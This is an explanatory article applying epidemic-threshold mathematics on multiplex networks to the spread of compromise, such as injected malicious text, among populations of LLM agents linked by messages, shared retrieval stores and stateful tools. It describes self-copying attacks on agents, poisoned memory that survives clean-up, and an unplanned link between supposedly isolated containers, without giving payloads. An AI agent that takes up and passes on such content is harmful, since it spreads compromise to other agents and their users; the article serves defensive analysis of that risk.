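# Epidemic thresholds on multiplex networks of overlapping communication channels

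## What are multiplex networks and epidemic thresholds?

A multiplex network has several layers, each containing the same nodes but a different kind of link. The places in a city, for example, are linked by bus routes in one layer and underground lines in another. An epidemic threshold is the point above which something that copies itself from node to node, such as a virus, a rumour or malicious text, can spread and sustain itself, and below which an outbreak dies out. The mathematics began with Daniel Bernoulli's work on disease in 1760 (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, 2014), and researchers now also apply it to populations of AI agents.

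### How agents' channels become layers

Here, an agent is a large language model plus the software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Each running copy is a separate agent because it has its own context (the text that the model works from). Two agents are linked when one can affect what the other does or knows. Reid and colleagues count any route that allows this, including a message, a call to a programming interface, or a file system that both agents read and write.

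A channel is such a route in the real system. A layer is the set of links that represents the channel in the model. The links have a direction, from the agent that can write to the agent that later reads:

- A message gives a link from the sender to each recipient.
- A shared retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which software fetches passages into an agent's context. It gives a link from every agent that can add a document to every agent that may later retrieve it, so five writers and forty other agents that only read make 200 links.
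- A common tool gives a link wherever one agent's use of it leaves something behind for another, such as a cached result, a file or a database record. A tool that keeps nothing between calls gives no links at all.

Representing a shared store as pairwise links from writers to readers is an approximation. The store can keep serving a harmful document after someone cleans the agent that wrote it, but a pairwise link stops transmitting anything as soon as the writer is clean.

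A shared space can quickly create many links. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a 2026 study of financial trading agents, every agent reads every post on a forum, so each agent is linked to all the others. Links can also be unplanned. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) started two supposedly separate environments of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments. Both containers had joined Docker's default network, and three new markers passed intact from one to the other. The transfer failed once the researchers switched off the receiver's network. The test ran no language model, so it showed that a route existed but not whether agents would use it. The researchers therefore draw a link in their contact graph only when one session takes in another's output.

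Each layer can be written as a table with one row and one column per agent. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i has a link to agent j in that layer and 0 if not. Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks*, describe a multiplex network with one such table per layer and a second set of tables for the connections between a node's own copies in different layers. They drop the second set when the copies are the same physical thing. Whether dropping it is right for agents depends on whether an agent can be compromised in one channel and clean in another, and much of the disagreement between multiplex models comes from this choice. Lee, Min and Goh (2015), in *Towards real-world complexity*, argue that the tables alone are never enough to solve a multiplex problem, since identical links can behave differently depending on how the functioning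 of one layer affects that of another.

### Compromise and recovery

An agent is compromised when it has taken up harmful content and may pass it on. An agent that reads a malicious message and ignores it isn't compromised. Wu and colleagues use a separate "exposed" state for a session that has received a harmful fragment but hasn't yet acted on it or repeated it. Compromise changes the agent's context, or the files and memory that feed the context, but not the model's weights, so two copies of one model can be in different states at the same time.

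Recovery means that the agent stops being a source. Wu and colleagues include sessions that correct themselves and sessions that an operator quarantines or resets. A reset has to clear the content from every place it could return from. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that deleting a malicious email leaves behind any memory it has already seeded, and that restoring a backup can bring the compromise back.

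Two standard models differ in what happens after recovery. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a recovered agent can be infected again. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), it cannot, because it has become immune or left the population. Both models use a transmission rate β, at which a compromised agent passes compromise along one link, and a recovery rate μ, at which a compromised agent becomes clean, so an agent stays compromised for 1/μ on average. An SIR outbreak always ends, while an SIS outbreak can persist at a steady level.

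SIS looks like the better default for language-model agents. Clearing a context removes the harmful text but leaves the agent as vulnerable as before, and Wu and colleagues give recovered sessions no lasting immunity. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-copying attacks on agents, also uses SIS, with a fixed chance of clean-up per cycle. SIR fits when the clean-up has a lasting effect, for example when the operator adds a filter that blocks that payload or retires the agent.

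### The threshold for one layer

The threshold follows from asking what happens when almost nobody is compromised. Let ρᵢ be the probability that agent i is compromised. Cleaning lowers it and transmission raises it, which for the SIS model gives

dρᵢ/dt = −μρᵢ + β(1 − ρᵢ) Σⱼ aⱼᵢρⱼ

The sum runs over the agents j that can write to i. The factor (1 − ρᵢ) is there because only a clean agent can become newly compromised. Early in an outbreak every ρ is tiny, so this factor is practically 1, and leaving it out (this is what "linearising" means) gives

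dρᵢ/dt ≈ −μρᵢ + β Σⱼ aⱼᵢρⱼ

What remains is a rule that takes a list of probabilities, one per agent, and replaces each entry with the total over the agents that write to it. For a layer in which every agent can reach every other, there is one list of positive numbers that the rule leaves unchanged in shape and only scales up. The scaling factor is the layer's largest eigenvalue, Λ. An outbreak can begin with any agent, but this shape grows faster than every other and soon dominates. For a list of this shape the sum is simply Λρᵢ, so

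dρᵢ/dt ≈ (βΛ − μ)ρᵢ

Compromise grows if βΛ is larger than μ, so the threshold for β/μ is 1/Λ. If every agent has 30 incoming and 30 outgoing links, all entries in the special list are equal. Adding up the entries over an agent's 30 incoming links then gives 30 times its own entry, so Λ is 30. In a layer where some agents have many more links than others, Λ usually exceeds the average number of incoming links per agent, because the outbreak concentrates among well-connected agents that keep passing it to one another.

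The same threshold applies to SIR in this approximation, because hardly any agents have recovered when an outbreak begins. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to every model in a standard survey of epidemic models. In all of them, the eigenvalue is the only property of an undirected network that affects the threshold.

The epidemic threshold can also be expressed through the reproduction number R, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises early on. If everyone has k links, a compromised agent transmits at rate β along each of them for a time 1/μ, so R = kβ/μ, and R exceeds 1 exactly when β/μ exceeds 1/k. When agents differ, a plain average no longer works, because it matters whom an agent compromises as well as how many. Epidemiologists then use the next-generation matrix, whose entry for a pair of agent types is the average number of agents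 of the second type that one agent of the first type compromises before it recovers. R is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. With a separate row for every agent and a single β and μ, the matrix is the layer's table of links multiplied by β/μ, so R = Λβ/μ, and R > 1 is equivalent to the eigenvalue condition β/μ > 1/Λ.

For agents, Wu and colleagues calculate each matrix entry from the rate at which a compromised session of one type sends content to the other type, the time it stays compromised, and the probability that the receiver adopts the content. Matsuoka shows why the whole matrix matters with a constructed example of two classes of agent. Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, since each has a within-class number below 1, but transmission between them raises R to 1.092. Isolation and limits on persistence reduce it to 0.381. The inputs are illustrative, not measured, and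 Wu and colleagues warn that a benchmark of single exposures is not enough to estimate R, which requires contact and recovery rates from a running system.

### What the formula leaves out

The threshold 1/Λ is a mean-field result, so its derivation treats the states of neighbouring agents as statistically independent, even though they are correlated. If agent j has just compromised agent i, then j is probably still compromised, and whatever i sends back to j has no effect, but the approximation counts it as new spread.

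Since this error runs in one direction, the formula still gives a guarantee. Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks*, shows that the true threshold is never below 1/Λ for SIS or SIR, even with directed links. Within the model, an operator who keeps β/μ under 1/Λ is therefore safe, while one who exceeds it may or may not have an epidemic. The formula is very accurate when every agent is linked to every other, and less accurate on a star, where all transmission passes through one centre. Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2016), in *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models*, tighten the condition by tracking pairs of neighbours. The formula fails badly on a ring. Each node there has two neighbours, so Λ is 2, yet *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* proves that an SIR outbreak on a ring can stay small even well past the supposed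 threshold. The infection can only spread left or right, and it eventually dies out in both directions.

"Sustains itself" here means lasting a long time, because a finite SIS population always ends up clean eventually, if only by chance. The threshold affects how long this takes. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report a proof that, when β/μ is below 1/Λ, the expected time is at most (log N + 1)/(1 − Λβ/μ) average recovery times for N agents. For 1,000 agents and R = 0.5, that bound is about 16 recovery times. Above the threshold, the time can grow exponentially with the number of agents, which for an operator is effectively permanent.

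The derivation also assumes that a compromised agent uses all its links at once, each at rate β. Some agents might instead send one message per step to a single contact of their choosing, so those with more contacts would send fewer messages to each on average. *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* (2014) calculates the threshold for this case. When the table holds the probabilities of contacting each neighbour, its largest eigenvalue is always 1 and the threshold is at β = μ, however the network is wired. Counting links is therefore appropriate only when sending to one agent doesn't use up the chance to send to another. That is plausible for a broadcast or a shared document, but less so for an agent that answers one request at a time.

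Using a single recovery rate μ for all agents is also a simplification, but it is easy to fix. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) shows that when agents recover at different rates μᵢ, the outbreak dies out if no eigenvalue of the matrix β·A − diag(μᵢ) has a positive real part, where A is the matrix of links.

### Why hubs push the threshold towards zero

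If one orchestrating agent exchanges messages with 10,000 workers that don't message each other, the average agent has about two links. Compromise can spread from the orchestrator to a worker and back along 10,000 routes. That is a factor of 100 for each of the two steps, so Λ = √10,000 = 100 and the mean-field threshold is 1/Λ = 0.01. With no hub and two links per agent, the threshold would be 0.5.

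More generally, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that when the number of links per agent varies widely, Λ grows with the square root of the largest number of links or with the ratio of the mean square to the mean, whichever is greater. If the largest hub keeps gaining links as the network grows, Λ grows without limit and the threshold 1/Λ approaches zero. Researchers disagreed over whether this produces a real epidemic or only activity that persists around the hubs. For networks whose link counts follow a power law (many agents with few links and a few with enormous numbers), Pastor-Satorras and colleagues cite a later proof that the infection persists for a time exponential in the network's size at any positive β/μ. Van Mieghem cautions that, in practice, a finite network always has a threshold above zero.

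Whether compromise can sustain itself depends on the direction of the links between agents. A hub that writes to 10,000 agents but reads from none of them creates no loop. A layer made only of such links has Λ = 0, so compromise cannot sustain itself there. One bad broadcast may still compromise thousands of readers at once, because the threshold describes whether spread sustains itself, not how large a single burst can be.

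### Two channels, each on its own

Suppose every agent in a large population has 30 message links, in and out, to other agents. Each agent also has 10 shared-tool links, say because it uses two tools that keep state and shares each with five others. For now, β is the same on every link in both channels, and so is μ. The message layer then has Λ = 30 and the tool layer has Λ = 10.

Suppose β/μ is 0.05, meaning that a compromised agent passes the compromise along each link an average of 0.05 times before the agent is cleaned.

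| Channel on its own | Links per agent (Λ) | Threshold (1/Λ) | R at β/μ = 0.05 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 30 | 0.033 | 1.5 | can take hold |
| Shared tools | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | dies out |

If the agents had only the shared tools, each first case would lead to about two compromised agents in all, including itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If they had only messages, the number of compromised agents would at first grow by a factor of about 1.65 per average recovery time. But the first agent may be cleaned before it passes anything on, and with R = 1.5, an outbreak that starts from a single agent dies out by chance about two times in three. If the outbreak persists, the share of agents compromised at any moment settles at one third in the SIS equation (1 − 1/R).

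The mean-field error doesn't change either conclusion. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe a refinement that tracks pairs of neighbours. For a layer where each agent has k two-way links, it raises the threshold from 1/k to 1/(k − 1), in effect leaving out the link through which the compromise arrived. The thresholds become 0.034 for messages and 0.111 for shared tools, and 0.05 still lies between them.

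Real agents would use both channels at once, so the population would have a single threshold. Salehi, Sharma and colleagues (2014) report in *Spreading processes in Multilayer Networks* that this threshold can be no higher than that of either layer alone.

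## When does the most connected channel alone set the threshold?

The joint threshold can lie just below that of the most connected layer or far below it, depending on how easily compromise passes between an agent's own channels. *Contact-based Social Contagion in Multiplex Networks* (Cozzo, Baños and colleagues, 2013) assumes that each agent has a separate state in each channel, so it can pass on harmful content in messages while its use of shared tools stays clean. In this model, the layer with the largest eigenvalue sets the threshold almost alone, as long as compromise doesn't pass too easily between an agent's channels.

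### A separate state in each channel

The model gives every agent one copy per layer, which records the agent's state in that channel. In the running example, each agent has a message copy with 30 links and a tool copy with 10. A compromised copy spreads compromise to other agents along the links of its own layer at rate β, and to the same agent's copy in the other layer at rate εβ. Each copy recovers separately, at rate μ. With ε = 0, the channels are independent. With ε = 1, an agent's compromised message copy compromises its tool copy at the same rate as one compromised linked agent does.

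Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that agent i's message copy and tool copy are compromised. Linearising as before gives

dpᵢ/dt ≈ −μpᵢ + β(Σⱼ aⱼᵢpⱼ + εqᵢ)

dqᵢ/dt ≈ −μqᵢ + β(Σⱼ bⱼᵢqⱼ + εpᵢ)

where a and b are the two layers' tables of links, A and B. The equations have the same form as the single-layer one, but the list of probabilities is twice as long. The table that goes with it, the combined matrix, has four blocks:

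| | Message copies | Tool copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Message copies** | A | ε·I |
| **Tool copies** | ε·I | B |

The block ε·I has ε where the row and column belong to the same agent, and 0 elsewhere. The threshold for β/μ is 1/Λ̄, where Λ̄ is the largest eigenvalue of the combined matrix.

Cozzo and colleagues work in discrete time, so many transmissions can happen in the same step. In *Disease Localization in Multilayer Networks*, Ferraz de Arruda, Cozzo and colleagues (2015) rebuild the model in continuous time and get the same matrix and similar behaviour. They also show that the mean-field approximation still overestimates spread, so 1/Λ̄ is a lower bound on the true threshold.

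### The perturbation argument

To see what a weak coupling does, Cozzo and colleagues start from ε = 0 and ask how Λ̄ changes when ε rises slightly. At ε = 0 the combined matrix is just two separate layers, and its largest eigenvalue Λ is that of the more connected one. To first order in ε, the standard result is

Λ̄ ≈ Λ + ε · (vᵀCv)/(vᵀv)

Here v is the leading eigenvector of the uncoupled matrix, and C has a 1 in each entry that links two copies of the same agent.

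If messages are clearly the more connected layer, v is positive for the message copies and zero for the tool copies. Multiplying by C swaps the values of each agent's two copies, so Cv is zero wherever v is positive. The product vᵀCv is therefore zero, and so is the first-order correction. To first order, the layer with the largest eigenvalue alone sets the threshold. Cozzo and colleagues call it the dominant layer.

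A compromise that crosses to the tool copy adds to the spread through messages only if it later crosses back. A round trip takes two crossings, so the effect is proportional to ε². Wang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of the Interconnected Network Structure on the Epidemic Threshold*, calculate this second-order term for two coupled networks and prove that it is always positive. When all agents within each layer have the same number of links, the term equals ε²/(Λ₁ − Λ₂). For layers of 30 and 10 links and ε = 1, the term is 1/20, so Λ̄ rises from 30 to only about 30.05.

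When the layers have nearly equal eigenvalues, v has positive entries for both sets of copies, so vᵀCv is no longer zero and Λ̄ grows in proportion to ε itself. Wang and colleagues prove that Λ̄ = Λ + ε for two identical layers. The effect grows with the number of channels. For example, five identical layers, each coupled to all the others, have Λ̄ = Λ + 4ε. The effect is weaker if different agents are central in different layers.

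Wang and colleagues consider equal eigenvalues rare, because two large networks seldom share one. But the weaker layer can matter even when the eigenvalues differ. If messages had 30 links per agent and tools had 29, ε = 1 would raise Λ̄ from 30 to 30.62, an increase 12 times as large as with 30 and 10 links. Whether the most connected channel alone sets the threshold therefore depends on the gap between the layers' eigenvalues relative to ε, so an operator can't determine it just by ranking the channels.

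### How well the dominant layer predicts the threshold

Cozzo and colleagues solved the model's equations numerically for two layers of 10,000 nodes each. The number of links per node followed a power law in each layer, with exponents 2.3 and 3.0, and the smaller exponent gives larger hubs. The whole system's threshold coincided with 1/Λ₁, the threshold of the layer with the larger hubs. This held even at ε = 1, although the derivation assumes that ε is much smaller than 1. They attribute this to the coupling adding few links compared with those inside the layers.

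With the layers coupled at ε = 2, compromise appeared in the weaker layer at a lower β/μ than that layer would need on its own. This happens because compromise keeps spreading into it from the dominant layer.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested the approximation on two layers of 1,000 nodes, with about eight links per node on average and leading eigenvalues of 42.64 and 21.29. The larger eigenvalue approximated Λ̄ well up to ε of about 1, and acceptably up to about 10. Beyond that, simulated outbreaks began below the threshold of either layer alone.

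These tests use synthetic networks, but the eigenvalues themselves give a limit that holds generally. For undirected layers with one copy of each agent in both, Λ̄ is never larger than

(Λ₁ + Λ₂ + √((Λ₁ − Λ₂)² + 4ε²)) / 2

This holds because the links within a layer can multiply spread by at most that layer's eigenvalue, and the coupling can multiply it by at most ε. For the pair of layers above, Λ̄ is at most 46.6 at ε = 10, about 9% above the dominant layer's 42.64.

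### The example with 30 and 10 links

Layers in which every agent has the same number of links reach this limit exactly. Hernàndez Tey and Cozzo (2026), in *Correlation-Based Diagnostics of Social Contagion Dynamics in Multiplex Networks*, derive the formula for such layers and simulate a pair with 30 and 10 links, the numbers in the running example. All message copies are alike, as are all tool copies, so one number for each layer is enough. If v₁ stands for the message copies and v₂ for the tool copies, then

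30v₁ + εv₂ = Λ̄v₁

10v₂ + εv₁ = Λ̄v₂

Rearranging gives (Λ̄ − 30)v₁ = εv₂ and (Λ̄ − 10)v₂ = εv₁. Multiplying the two equations removes v₁ and v₂:

(Λ̄ − 30)(Λ̄ − 10) = ε²

The larger solution is Λ̄ = 20 + √(100 + ε²). The ratio v₂/v₁ also shows how likely a tool copy is to be compromised early in an outbreak, compared with a message copy.

| Coupling ε | Λ̄ | Threshold for β/μ | Tool copies compared with message copies |
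|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.0333 | 0% |
| 1 | 30.05 | 0.0333 | 5% |
| 10 | 34.14 | 0.0293 | 41% |
| 20 | 42.36 | 0.0236 | 62% |

At ε = 1, the tool channel lowers the threshold by less than 0.2%. At ε = 20 it lowers it by 29%.

The change from one behaviour to the other happens when ε is around 20, the difference between the eigenvalues. A tool copy has 20 fewer links than its agent's message copy, so the two can be equally infected only if the supply from the message copy, which is equivalent to ε links, makes up for about 20 links. By the second equation, v₂ can equal v₁ only if ε = Λ̄ − 10, which is at least 20. The change is gradual because Λ̄ rises with ε, and at ε = 10 it is already 14% higher than at ε = 0.

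The coupling also has to work in both directions to lower the threshold. The product ε₁₂ε₂₁ replaces ε² in the formula, where ε₁₂ measures how readily compromise passes from the message copy to the tool copy and ε₂₁ measures the reverse. If compromise can pass from messages to tools but never back, the product is 0 and the threshold stays at exactly 1/30, however strong the one-way coupling is. Battiston and colleagues similarly report that making the links between an agent's copies directional greatly weakens the effect of coupling on the threshold.

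### Why very strong coupling drives the threshold towards zero

For large ε the formula becomes Λ̄ ≈ 20 + ε, so the threshold falls towards zero however few links the agents have to one another. This happens because an agent's tool copy and message copy keep reinfecting each other whenever one recovers. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues find numerically that compromise persists even when transmission within the layers is close to zero.

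The mean-field approximation exaggerates the effect. Its equations predict that a pair of copies can sustain compromise forever once εβ exceeds μ, but a single pair always ends up clean eventually. Starting with one compromised copy, the average time until both are clean is (1 + εβ/2μ) average recovery times. If compromise passes between the copies at ten times the recovery rate, that is six recovery times. This time grows without limit as ε rises, giving the agent longer to compromise others.

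This depends on each copy recovering separately, as it would if an operator cleared an agent's conversation but left a poisoned file that the agent soon read again. If the operator resets the whole agent at once, both copies recover together and can't reinfect each other. Strong coupling then compromises the agent in every channel almost immediately, and the threshold levels off at 1/40, the value for an agent with 40 links.

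Hernàndez Tey and Cozzo tested strong coupling in simulations with ε = 25. The eigenvalue predicted the threshold well when every agent in a layer had the same number of links. In a second pair of layers, agents were linked at random, with averages of 30 and 10 links. Outbreaks there began at a β/μ of about 1/43, while the formula gives 1/47, so it again underestimated the threshold, which is the safer direction of error.

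### Localised and delocalised spread

The threshold doesn't measure how spread is divided between the layers. Spread is localised when nearly all of it takes place in one layer, and delocalised when both layers carry a similar share. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measure this with the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of the leading eigenvector v, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If v is spread evenly over the N node copies in the messaging layer, each entry is 1/√N and the ratio is 1/N. If it is spread evenly over all 2N copies in both layers, the ratio is 1/(2N).

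In the running example with β/μ = 0.05 and ε = 1, solving the full SIS equations gives a steady state in which about 34% of message copies and 3% of tool copies are compromised. The tool layer can't sustain compromise on its own, since its R is 0.5, but it doubles any compromise that reaches it. The spread is localised in messages, even though some tool copies are always compromised.

The system can leave this state in two ways. If β/μ rises above 0.1, the tool layer can sustain compromise by itself. If ε rises towards 20, the layers become active together, whether or not the tool layer could sustain compromise alone. At β/μ = 0.05 and ε = 20, the same equations give 56% of message copies and 44% of tool copies. Hernàndez Tey and Cozzo treat these as two separate delocalised regimes. In *Eigenvector Localization and Universal Regime Transitions in Multiplex Networks* (2024), they had already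 derived approximate formulas for the coupling at which localisation ends and checked them in simulations.

The two routes look different in simulations. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how much the number of compromised copies fluctuated relative to its average, a quantity that peaks near a threshold. With weak coupling, they found two peaks, one for each layer. The second peak faded as the coupling grew and disappeared once ε passed about 1, leaving a single threshold.

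The second peak isn't a true threshold, because the weaker layer always has some compromised nodes once the dominant layer has an outbreak. The researchers checked this by simulating layers of 50,000 nodes with averages of 16 and 12 links per node. When transmission was strong enough to sustain compromise only in the first layer and the coupling was very weak, a small but nonzero share of the second layer's nodes was compromised, on the order of one in 50,000.

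With three channels, it also matters which channels connect directly. In one test by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, compromise could pass between two well-connected layers only through a third with the smallest eigenvalue. The second peak appeared at a higher transmission rate than in the other arrangements, so the weak middle layer acted as a barrier. The paper's abstract describes the barrier as the layer with the largest eigenvalue, but in both the tested arrangement and the conclusions it is the layer with the smallest. For agents, this suggests that a store through which all content must pass from messages to tools could slow the spread of compromise to tools, if few agents pick up compromise from that store.

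### Activity can change which layer is dominant

Counting links shows which layer has the greater potential for spread, but agents may not use all their links. The model of Cozzo and colleagues therefore includes an activity level, the number of contacts that a copy makes in each time step. Each contact goes to a random neighbour, possibly the same one twice. With k links and an activity of s, the probability that a compromised copy contacts a given neighbour at least once in a step is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ˢ. These probabilities replace the 1s in the layer's table. If every agent has k links, the layer's eigenvalue becomes

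k · (1 − (1 − 1/k)ˢ)

This is 1 for a single contact per step, the case described earlier, and approaches k as activity increases.

Suppose agents use all 10 of their tool links at every step but make only 10 message contacts. The message layer's eigenvalue falls from 30 to 8.6, and the tool layer becomes dominant. The message layer becomes dominant again at about 12 contacts per step. In the pair of power-law layers that Cozzo and colleagues studied, the layer with fewer large hubs could become dominant only if the other layer made fewer than 32 contacts per step.

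The chance of compromise per contact matters in the same way. Cozzo and colleagues assume the same ratio of β to μ in every layer. If the ratio differs between layers, each layer's table has to be multiplied by that layer's ratio before the eigenvalues are compared. In the running example with all links in use, tools would become dominant if a tool result were more than three times as likely as a message to compromise the agent that reads it.

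Cozzo and colleagues conclude that an operator needs to know the links and activity of every layer to tell whether the system is near its threshold. They also claim that, once the dominant layer is known, the operator can analyse that layer alone. This is reasonable for the threshold when ε is small compared with the gap between the eigenvalues. It is not enough for judging how much compromise there will be, because the dominant layer's eigenvalue does not measure what has built up in the other layers.

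### What studies of interconnected networks add

Related research joins two separate populations, such as two species, instead of two copies of the same agents. The mathematics is nearly the same, because links between the populations take the place of the coupling. *The structure and dynamics of multilayer networks* reports that different approaches to the SIS model agree on the main result that an epidemic can persist in the joined system at a transmission rate too low to sustain it in either network alone.

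Saumell-Mendiola, Serrano and Boguñá (2012), in *Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks*, derive the condition for this. When every node in a network has the same number of links, it reduces to

(1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) < (εβ/μ)²

where R₁ and R₂ are the reproduction numbers of the separate networks, both below 1. The left side measures how far the two networks are from sustaining spread, and the right side is the strength of a round trip between them. The formula for regular layers gives exactly the same condition.

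At β/μ = 0.03, messages have R = 0.9 and tools have R = 0.3, so neither channel can sustain compromise alone, but together they can if ε is above 8.8. If both channels had 30 links per agent, an ε of 3.3 would be enough. Weak coupling can therefore sustain compromise when both channels are close to their thresholds, but a channel far below its threshold needs much stronger coupling to make a difference.

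Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues checked their theory in simulations with a million nodes in each network. The simulated thresholds were slightly higher than predicted, as the mean-field error would suggest. Subtracting one contact per node to correct for this error raised the predictions too far, so all the simulated thresholds lay between the original and corrected predictions.

*Effect of Coupling on the Epidemic Threshold in Interconnected Complex Networks* (2012) extends the eigenvalue approach to networks with different infection strengths. It expresses the threshold of one network as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that includes the other network and the links between them.

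The studies disagree on whether one network can have an epidemic while the other stays free of it. Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues find that this can't happen in the SIS model. *Epidemics on Interconnected Networks* (2012) finds that it can in the SIR model, and introduces the term "mixed phase" for it. The difference comes largely from the models. An SIS epidemic in one network keeps infecting the other, so the second network always has some infection, whereas an SIR epidemic ends, and the cases it causes in the second network before then may start only short chains of infection.

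The SIS result also fits with localisation. The weaker channel always has some compromise, but possibly too little for an operator to find by sampling. So when agents become vulnerable again after a reset, a clean sample from one channel is weak evidence that the others are clean.

### Why merging the layers can mislead

An operator who simplifies the analysis by putting every link into one graph may underestimate the threshold. Cozzo and colleagues merged each agent's copies into one node that kept the links of both layers. The merged graph had a larger eigenvalue than the multiplex network, and so a lower threshold. At the same β/μ, predicted compromise was up to twice as high as in the multiplex network.

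In the running example, merging the channels gives every agent 40 links, and the threshold is 0.025. The per-channel model with ε = 1 has a threshold of 0.033. When β/μ is between these two values, only the merged graph predicts an outbreak. At β/μ = 0.05, the merged graph predicts that 50% of agents are compromised.

Part of the twofold gap may arise because Cozzo and colleagues average over copies in the multiplex network, so an agent compromised only in messages counts as half. In the example with ε = 1, the average over copies is 18%, but between 34% and 37% of agents are compromised in at least one channel. The merged graph gives 50%, which is 2.7 times the average over copies but only about 1.4 times the share of agents. It overstates the spread by either measure, but how much depends on whether the operator cares about copies or agents.

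Averaging the layers instead of adding them causes the opposite error, a threshold that is too high. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues prove that the averaged network never has a larger eigenvalue than the multiplex network. For layers with 30 and 10 links per node and ε = 1, the averaged network has an eigenvalue of 21, and so a threshold of 0.048. An operator who relied on this threshold would think the system was safe at β/μ = 0.04, which is above the actual threshold of 0.033.

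All of these comparisons assume that an agent can be compromised in one channel and clean in another. If an agent compromised through any channel can spread the compromise through all of them, the 40 links do add up, and merging the channels is the correct calculation.

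## When do the channels add together?

Channels add together under agent-wide compromise, where an agent compromised through one channel can spread the compromise through all of them. Disease models usually make the same assumption. Battiston and colleagues note that a person who catches an infection through one kind of contact is immediately infectious through every other kind. Each agent then has a single state instead of one per channel, so the coupling ε between its copies drops out of the model. A compromised agent can spread the compromise through both messages and shared tools, and one clean-up removes it from both.

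### One state per agent

Let A and B again be the tables of links for messages and shared tools, with entries aⱼᵢ and bⱼᵢ. Compromise passes along a message link at rate β₁ and along a tool link at rate β₂. With one probability ρᵢ per agent, the SIS equation becomes

dρᵢ/dt = −μρᵢ + (1 − ρᵢ) Σⱼ (β₁aⱼᵢ + β₂bⱼᵢ)ρⱼ

The only change from the single-layer equation is the bracket inside the sum. If agent j can reach agent i by both routes, i faces two independent chances of compromise, and their rates add. Linearising as before leaves a rule based on the table β₁A + β₂B, so compromise grows if

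Λ(β₁A + β₂B) > μ

where Λ(·) stands for the largest eigenvalue of the table in brackets.

In the running example with equal rates, the merged graph has 40 links per agent, so the threshold for β/μ is 1/40, compared with 1/30 for messages alone. At β/μ = 0.03, neither channel can sustain compromise alone, but together they have R = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the SIS equation gives a steady state with about 17% of agents compromised. When each channel had a separate state, spread at this rate needed strong coupling between the channels.

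The channels also add when their transmission rates differ. For these two layers, R = (30β₁ + 10β₂)/μ. If β₁/μ is 0.02 and a tool result is three times as likely as a message to compromise the agent that reads it, each channel has R = 0.6 and the total is again 1.2.

### How much a second channel can add

Write M₁ for β₁A and M₂ for β₂B. If every link runs both ways, with the same rate in each direction, then

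max(Λ(M₁), Λ(M₂)) ≤ Λ(M₁ + M₂) ≤ Λ(M₁) + Λ(M₂)

The largest eigenvalue of M₁ + M₂ is at least that of the stronger channel and at most the sum of the two channels' largest eigenvalues. Both limits hold because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix M is the maximum of vᵀMv/vᵀv over all nonzero vectors v. For M₁ + M₂, this ratio is the sum of one part per channel, and neither part can exceed that channel's largest eigenvalue, which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, let M₁ be the stronger channel and choose a v with no negative entries that maximizes its part. M₂ has no negative entries either, so its part cannot reduce the total.

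Two layers reach the upper limit when the same v gives each layer its largest value. This happens when, within each layer, every agent has the same number of links, which is why 30 and 10 add to exactly 40. The combined value is 30 if messages link only one half of the population and shared tools link only the other half, because no agent uses both channels. Most systems fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends largely on whether the same agents are well connected in both channels.

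The lower limit means that an added channel can never raise the threshold. This doesn't depend on the mean-field approximation or on two-way links, because a new channel gives agents extra ways to become compromised and takes none away. If the same outbreak runs with and without the new channel, and chance events in the old channels are identical, every agent that becomes compromised without the new channel also becomes compromised with it.

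The argument assumes that agents keep using the old channels as much as before. *Multilayer networks* (2015) describes a process in which each node picks one layer at random and spreads only along its links there. In the running example, agents would then use messages half the time and tools half the time, so the effective eigenvalue would be 20, the average of 30 and 10. The threshold would be 1/20, which is higher than for agents that only send messages. So moving some activity to a less connected channel can make a population safer, but adding activity there without reducing it elsewhere can't.

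It also assumes that the new channel carries compromise. Battiston and colleagues review models in which a disease spreads in one layer and awareness of it in another, and aware people are less likely to catch the disease. If awareness spreads too weakly to sustain itself, the disease threshold doesn't change. Otherwise, the threshold rises with the share of people who are aware. A channel that agents use to warn one another could raise the threshold in the same way, if the warnings make agents harder to compromise.

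### One-way channels can form a loop

The upper limit fails when links run one way. Suppose agent 1 can influence agent 2 only by message, at rate β₁, and agent 2 can influence agent 1 only by writing to a shared store that agent 1 reads, at rate β₂.

| | Messages only | Store only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate from agent 1 to agent 2 | β₁ | 0 | β₁ |
| Rate from agent 2 to agent 1 | 0 | β₂ | β₂ |
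| Largest eigenvalue | 0 | 0 | √(β₁β₂) |

Neither channel contains a loop of its own, so each has an eigenvalue of 0, like the hub that writes to agents but never reads from them. With both channels, look for a pair of numbers v₁ and v₂ that the rule only scales up:

β₂v₂ = Λv₁

β₁v₁ = Λv₂

Multiplying the two equations cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves Λ² = β₁β₂, so Λ = √(β₁β₂). The upper limit would have given 0 + 0 = 0. The square root appears because going once around the loop takes two transmissions and Λ measures growth per transmission.

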